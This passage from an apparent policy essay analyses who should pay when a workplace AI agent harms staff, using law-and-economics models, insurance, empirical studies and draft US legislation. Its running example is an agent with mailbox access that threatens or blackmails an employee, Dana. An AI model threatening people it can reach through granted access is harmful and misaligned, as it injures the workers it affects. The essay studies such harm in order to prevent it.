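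Legal scholar Anat Lior is less worried about the gap. She told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that existing technology and cyber policies already cover much of what AI does, and that insurers could adapt them instead of excluding AI broadly. She is a consultant to an insurer, Relm. Her view is general, so an employer would do better to ask its own insurer whether its policy covers, for example, a threat that its agent sends to an employee. English law requires a business to disclose material facts when it buys insurance, and an agent's ability to read and send all staff mail may well be one.

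Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance designed for AI. Rooprai and Saini list poor model performance, false output and intellectual property infringement among the risks it covers. A threat based on accurate information does not fall under any of these, so an employer would need to check whether the policy also covers harmful actions. AIUC combines insurance for agents with a safety standard that outsiders can audit (Fortune, 2025). Such a standard may also affect how much freedom employers give their agents.

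In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over rogue agents. According to a summary on the Chinese news site Sina, incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had led insurers and their lawyers to examine whether they would have to pay if victims sued. Insurance executives also expected that the heads of AI companies could face lawsuits over their models' behaviour, and that directors' and officers' insurance might have to pay. The report is good evidence that insurers take the risk seriously, but it concerns expected claims, mainly against developers, and does not establish that any policy would pay an employee blackmailed by her employer's agent.

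## How liability affects the freedom given to agents

An employer that expects to pay for harm caused by its AI agent's threats has a reason to limit in advance what the agent may read and send. *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, sets out the usual model of this choice.

In the model, a company spends x on precautions. An accident causes harm h and has probability p(x), which falls as the company spends more, so the expected harm is p(x)h. The best result for society is the lowest total of precaution spending and expected harm, x + p(x)h. A company that always pays for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. A company that pays only a share s of the harm minimises x + s × p(x)h instead, and takes too little care.

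### The employer's choice

In this invented example, all figures are in thousands of pounds a year. An agent with full autonomy carries a 1% risk of an incident that causes a loss of 2,000, so the expected harm is 20. If a manager has to approve sensitive messages, the manager's time costs 12 and the risk falls to 0.2%, which reduces the expected harm to 4. The total cost is then 16 rather than 20, so approval is better for society.

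An employer that bears share s of the loss compares 20s with 12 + 4s. It requires approval only if 20s is larger, so s has to be above 0.75. Several ordinary circumstances can push the share below that:

| Circumstance | Employer's share | Its cost with full autonomy | Its cost with approval | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for the whole loss | 1 | 20 | 16 | Approval |
| A statute caps damages at 1,400 | 0.7 | 14 | 14.8 | Full autonomy |
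| Only 60% of victims find out and sue | 0.6 | 12 | 14.4 | Full autonomy |
| It can pay only 1,000 before it is insolvent | 0.5 | 10 | 14 | Full autonomy |

Title VII, the American discrimination statute, has such a cap, which limits combined compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per claimant, even against the largest employers. Undetected harm is probably more common. Dana knew about the threat because the agent sent it to her, but an employee who loses a promotion because of something an agent inferred from his mail may never find out. Liability therefore gives employers less reason to prevent harms that employees are unlikely to notice than obvious ones.

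A cap in a contract between companies, by contrast, moves the loss from one company to the other. In the earlier example of a £200,000 award, the supplier's cap raised the employer's share from 40% to 75%. The two settings would cost the same for an employer that expected to bear exactly 75% of every loss. The cap looks unfair to the employer, but it gives the employer more reason to require approval and the supplier less reason to improve its product.

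The model leaves out some consequences that make real employers more careful, such as bad publicity and staff quitting. It also assumes the employer knows the risk. A manager who has watched an agent work well for six months may think the risk is close to zero, and the threat of damages then has little effect on their decision.

### When a safer model costs less than tighter limits

Suppose the developer can halve the risk by spending 3 per customer on safety training. Full autonomy then costs 13, the developer's 3 plus expected harm of 10, which is less than the 16 for approval with the ordinary model. Adding approval to the safer model would raise the total to 17, because approval would still cost 12 but would now prevent only 8 of harm. The best outcome in this example is therefore a safer model with no new limits on the agent.

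Whether the companies reach that outcome depends on how the law divides the loss between them. The table covers the case where they together pay for all the harm and do not bargain with each other over precautions.

| Developer's share | Employer's share | What the developer does | What the employer does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Nothing | Requires approval | 16 |
| 28% | 72% | Nothing | Allows full autonomy | 20 |
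| 50% | 50% | Makes the model safer | Allows full autonomy | 13 |
| 100% | 0% | Makes the model safer | Allows full autonomy | 13 |

The worst result comes from assigning 28% of the loss to the developer and 72% to the employer, even though this looks like a reasonable compromise. The developer would save only 2.8 by spending 3, so it does nothing. The employer's share is just too small to make it require approval.

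The result also depends on the price of approval. If approval cost less than 9, using the ordinary model with approval would be the cheapest option. An approval step that covers only messages about an employee's private life might well cost less than 9, so an employer can't use this example to justify refusing a cheap safeguard while it waits for better models.

Gabison and Xian, like Haykel, apply the idea of the "least-cost avoider", which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian note that users may be unable to find a defect in an agent, or to change how the agent works if they find one. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks that developers are often in the best position to prevent harm because they control the training data and safety protocols. This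 argument is less convincing for workplace agents than for consumer products, because an employer that can't retrain the model can still quickly cut off the agent's access to a mailbox.

### When contracts would produce the safer model

The companies might reach the best outcome by agreement. If the employer bears the whole loss, it requires approval with the ordinary model and expects to pay 16. With the safer model, it could allow full autonomy and expect losses of 10, so it would pay up to 6 more for it. The improvement costs the developer 3, so any price increase between 3 and 6 would benefit both companies.

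This is an application of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain easily will reach the efficient result regardless of who is initially liable. Gabison and Xian add that legislators and courts must first clarify the parties' rights and liabilities. Legislators and courts have not yet done so for workplace agents.

Even if the law is clear, the employer may not be able to tell whether the model is safer, so a developer could charge the higher price and skip the training. The employer could ask the developer to back its promise by covering any losses, but developers' standard terms cap what they owe, and small employers rarely negotiate those terms.

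Workers are not party to the contract between the employer and the developer, so the two companies consider only the losses they expect to pay. The safer model costs 3 units and prevents 10 units of harm, so it is worthwhile for the companies only if together they bear more than 30% of the harm. If most victims never sue, a contract can suit both companies perfectly even though the agent is still dangerous to staff.

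### Negligence or strict liability

In Shavell's basic model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. The employer requires approval under either rule, because strict liability makes it pay for whatever harm remains, while negligence lets it pay nothing if it was careful.

Negligence and strict liability can lead employers to different choices when damages fall short of the harm. Under negligence, if courts regard approval as reasonable care, an employer that requires it pays 12 and does not pay for the remaining harm. An employer that allows full autonomy pays 20s, so the employer requires approval if s is above 0.6, compared with 0.75 under strict liability. A company that could pay only 1,400 of a 2,000 loss (s = 0.7) would choose approval under negligence and full autonomy under strict liability. However, when an employer requires approval under negligence, workers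 bear the remaining harm of 4.

Negligence is also harder for a court to apply than strict liability. Shavell explains that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm, but under negligence it must work out the best level of care and compare it with what the defendant did. Because industry practice is so new, a judge could easily accept full autonomy as reasonable when it isn't, which would remove the employer's incentive to limit it.

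Courts also cannot observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell, 2024). A court can establish that a manager approved an agent's message, but it will struggle to find out how carefully the manager read it. Strict liability encourages every kind of care, including the kinds courts cannot observe, and Shavell counts this among its main advantages.

Strict liability also discourages companies from using agents whose cost to society exceeds their benefit. Suppose an agent with an approval step brings its employer a benefit of 14. Under negligence the agent costs the employer 12, so the employer uses it, although its cost to society is 16. Under strict liability the employer would pay the full 16 and would not use it. A careful company under negligence keeps expanding an activity until the benefit of one more use equals the cost of care, x*. It should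 stop earlier, when the benefit equals x* + p(x*)h, which includes the expected harm that remains despite the care.

Shavell first developed this argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which assumed that the parties did not mind risk and that the legal system cost nothing to run. Those assumptions matter because a small employer may give up a useful agent for fear of one ruinous claim, and because strict liability produces more successful claims, though each may be simpler to decide. Strict liability can also reduce the use of agents too much if they benefit people other than the employer.

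Another objection to strict liability in the model is that fully compensated victims have less reason to avoid danger. This objection has little force at work. Dana could not reasonably stop using the company's mail, and her employer chose the agent without her input.

In English law, vicarious liability covers human employees but not agents. This in effect gives the employer in this example a subsidy of 4 a year for replacing a person with an equally risky agent. Lim and Morgan's argument for treating employees and agents alike therefore has an economic basis as well as a moral one.

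### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to pay a large award, however clear its liability. A start-up that supplies agents to a thousand offices may not have enough money to cover a single serious incident. A larger company can create the same problem deliberately by putting a risky product into a subsidiary.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants whose parent companies gained protection from the decision with plants whose parents did not. Toxic emissions from the subsidiaries of protected parents rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the parents invested less in pollution controls and not because the subsidiaries produced more.

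Compulsory insurance can help. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage. About 5% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones that tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental results improved sharply afterwards.

The same policy could work for suppliers of AI agents, but only if the insurer charges more for riskier agents. If the premium is the same with or without an approval step, the supplier bears effectively none of the loss when it decides whether to include one. Insurers had decades of claims to use in pricing oil wells, but they have hardly any for workplace agents. For the first few years, a compulsory policy might therefore do more to compensate injured workers than to improve safety. It would also keep some small suppliers with safe products out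 of the market.

### Why liability can discourage monitoring

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman showed that holding a company strictly liable when its employees break the law can make it monitor them less. Monitoring deters some wrongs, but it also exposes others that nobody would have discovered, and the company then has to pay for them. If this adds more to the company's liability than deterrence saves, a company that wants to save money will monitor less.

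This could happen with AI agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer's agents commit ten wrongs a year, and each costs the employer 50 in damages if the victim finds out. Without monitoring, two victims find out and the employer pays 100. Monitoring costs 10 and cuts the number of wrongs to six, but its records reveal four of them to the victims. The employer then pays 200 in damages plus 10 for monitoring. Its total bill more than doubles, even though its agents commit 40% fewer wrongs.

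Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed system, in which companies remain liable but face lower penalties if they monitor, report and cooperate. If the law reduced damages to reward the employer, injured workers would fund that incentive through lower compensation. In the example, a fine of more than 110 for failing to monitor would make it cheaper for the employer to monitor than not to, without reducing any victim's compensation.

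The argument needs some adjustment for software. An employee who knows that the company checks his mail may behave better because he fears dismissal, but an agent has no job to lose, so monitoring it works mainly by letting someone stop a message or withdraw the agent's access. Filters that block a threat before it reaches anyone are least affected by the problem, since a message that nobody receives seldom leads to a claim. Reviews of past conduct are affected much more, because they uncover wrongs that have already happened.

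American policy may be making this tension worse. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The administration also wants private liability to keep AI safe, so each disclosure may help someone sue. A duty to disclose cannot solve the problem by itself, because a company that doesn't look for incidents will have none to disclose.

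### Evidence on safety

The evidence on whether liability makes products and workplaces safer comes from other industries and is mixed. Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when some states changed their liability rules and others did not. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were followed by more complications in labour and more caesarean sections. This fits the model, in which a cap lowers the share of the harm that the doctor pays for.

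The same study found that complications fell in states that restricted joint and several liability. A likely reason is that doctors there can no longer rely on a wealthier hospital to pay for their mistakes. Joint and several liability makes it easiest for Dana to collect her damages, but it may therefore weaken the incentive to prevent harm for whichever company she does not pursue, unless the company that pays her can reliably recover a share from the other through a contribution claim.

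Evidence from workplaces is closer to Dana's situation, but it is mixed. Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American job fatality rates would have been more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. Large employers pay premiums that reflect their own injury records, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents. But Fishback found in 1987 that fatality rates in early twentieth-century coal mining rose by roughly a fifth where workers' compensation replaced negligence liability. Miners worked out of sight of their supervisors, so employers found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them. An employer that cannot practically supervise thousands of agent messages might make the same calculation.

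A 1994 American law freed the makers of small aircraft from most claims once an aircraft was eighteen years old. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) reports that after an aircraft passed that age, accidents became less likely and owners and pilots took more care. This supports the worry that employers would become careless if developers paid for all the harm. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who crashes may die, whereas the person who sets an agent's permissions risks somebody else's health.

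### Evidence on innovation

Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) is the study most relevant to developers, because it concerns companies that supply one ingredient of another company's product. DuPont had sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants, each containing only a few cents' worth of the material. The implants failed in many patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers at about the same time, and several large ones stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

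Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Liability aimed at the suppliers therefore mainly hurt innovation by the implant makers who were their customers. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such liability.

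The comparison between an AI developer and DuPont is weaker than it looks, although a developer could argue that it too sells a general-purpose ingredient and cannot follow every use. DuPont could give up the implant market with almost no loss of income, whereas the leading developers depend on business customers for much of theirs. An AI agent can also choose a harmful action, which Teflon could not, and DuPont could not have removed the danger by changing how it made Teflon for all customers. The analogy fits better for a developer that earns very little from a risky use, such as a company that gives its model away.

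Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that liability's effect on research spending depends on how large the liability is. Higher liability costs went with more research spending at low and moderate levels, because manufacturers designed safer products, but with less at very high levels. For the average company in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Research spending is an indirect measure of safety, and the data come from manufacturing in the 1980s, so the results are weak evidence of where the turning point would be for AI.

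### Strict liability for developers

Eastland reports that in October 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak and few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes harm. In terms of the model, neither the employer nor the developer knows its share of the liability, so neither can sensibly decide how much to spend.

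Members of Congress have responded with several drafts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That rule would suit Dana's case unusually well if a customer's employee counts as a third party, because nobody intended the threat. The bill would also introduce civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

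The draft is far from becoming law. Hashim and colleagues count one Republican supporter and note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The draft would also require developers to report incidents, so its sponsors will have to deal with the problem Arlen and Kraakman identified.

Other American proposals would help Dana to different degrees:

- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
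- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, as a statement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2025), *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, explains. This would settle the argument over whether an agent is a product at all.
- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It would probably not cover Dana's agent, which used access that her employer had given it.
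- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

*The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026) argues for strict liability because it would move the risk from society to the companies that expect to profit. In the worked example, a developer that paid for everything would make its model safer, and the total cost would fall to 13.

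But the employer would then pay nothing, which is a serious weakness if approval costs little. Suppose approval costs 5 instead of 12. The best outcome is then to use the ordinary model with approval, for a total of 9. An employer that bears none of the loss will not spend even 5, so the total stays at 13. The AI LEAD Act comes close to putting employers in this position. Under the bill's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, anyone who uses an AI system commercially is a deployer, which includes an employer. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent.

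Supporters can answer that a developer that pays for every incident would control its customers more closely. It could charge more for unsupervised use or remove the setting that turns off approval. This is plausible if the developer runs the model on its own servers. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot control customers this way, and it may have no income from the model to pay Dana with.

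A better rule would let Dana recover in full from the developer or supplier, and let that company recover part of the money from an employer that had ignored instructions or removed a safeguard. The company and the employer would then both have a reason to take care. Most American states protect employers from such contribution claims and would have to lift that protection.

### Punitive damages for near misses

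Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no court to hear the claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. These damages would be for the risk the developer took, and would not require proof that the developer was malicious or reckless.

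Suppose the same flaw causes one £1 billion disaster for every 1,000 incidents like Dana's, and the developer could never pay for a loss that large. Each incident then represents £1 million of harm that nobody would otherwise pay for. A court would award Dana £200,000 for her own loss plus £1 million in punitive damages.

The estimate of one in 1,000 is a problem because nobody can measure the probability, and changing it to one in 100 would multiply the punitive award by ten. Weil's supporters can reply that the law now treats the probability as zero, which is also an estimate and almost certainly a worse one. That is fair in principle, but a jury would still have to choose a figure after hearing experts who disagree widely.

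The proposal also conflicts with existing law. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. It held in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. English courts award punitive damages only in narrow categories, mainly for oppressive conduct by officials and for wrongs committed for profit. Legislation could widen the English categories but could not remove the American constitutional limits.

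Weil's idea would also worsen the monitoring problem, because a developer that had to pay an extra £1 million for each near miss would have a strong reason not to look for them. The idea therefore makes most sense when combined with outside inspection, and for dangers much greater than blackmail in an office.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects companies that meet certain conditions from some claims. Haykel describes two American examples. SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would let private bodies licensed by the state's attorney general certify developers. Certified developers could use the certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products. In return, developers would have to publish details of their products'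 training data, limits and known failures.

These schemes can reward monitoring and openness, which ordinary liability may punish. But Haykel warns that certifiers that depend on developers' fees may compete by being lenient, and that an audit can be out of date within weeks. Certification also gives a company no reason to do more than the certificate's conditions require. In the worked example, a protected developer would spend the extra 3 on safety only if the certifier required it.

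A broad safe harbour would be bad for Dana because it could remove her claim against the developer without giving her anything in return. Haykel suggests a narrower version, which would protect developers only from claims by the customers that chose to use the agent. Bystanders could still sue. Dana never agreed to the agent's use, so she should count as a bystander, but the law would have to make clear that employees do. However, developers' standard terms already limit what customers can claim, so the narrower version might not give developers enough reason to join.

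### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims regardless of who was to blame. The American fund for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel. An AI fund could pay a worker like Dana within months, and she would not have to explain how the model works or prove that anyone was careless.

Such a fund needs a list of covered injuries and a payment amount for each. That list is much easier to draw up for vaccines than for agents that can threaten, expose or defame people in ways nobody has yet seen. Haykel also points out that the safest developers might leave a voluntary fund to avoid paying for the others' mistakes.

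The fund's effect on incentives depends on who pays into it and how much. The vaccine fund charges a flat tax on each dose. If every developer paid the same amount per agent, a developer that spent 3 to halve the risk would get nothing back, so it would not spend the money. Haykel's more promising model is the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from those responsible. Victims then don't have to wait for a decision about who was to blame, although somebody still has to make that decision eventually.

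A fund to compensate people harmed by AI agents would help Dana most if it covered the fear and humiliation that workers' compensation leaves out, but those losses are the hardest to verify and easiest to exaggerate.

### The withdrawn EU directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the new product liability directive, the proposal was not limited to manufacturers or to particular kinds of damage, so it could have helped people bringing claims under national law for discrimination or loss of privacy.

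The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the product liability rules and would add another layer of regulation. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the case for a new European approach. Recent incidents with AI agents had revived the debate.

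The directive would have given Dana limited help. She would still have had to prove that her employer was at fault and that the agent's message made her ill, because the presumption would have linked the employer's fault only to what the agent did. The disclosure rules would not have helped her either, because her agent was probably not high-risk. But even a modest presumption would have raised the expected cost of careless settings for employers, since more injured workers could have won their cases.
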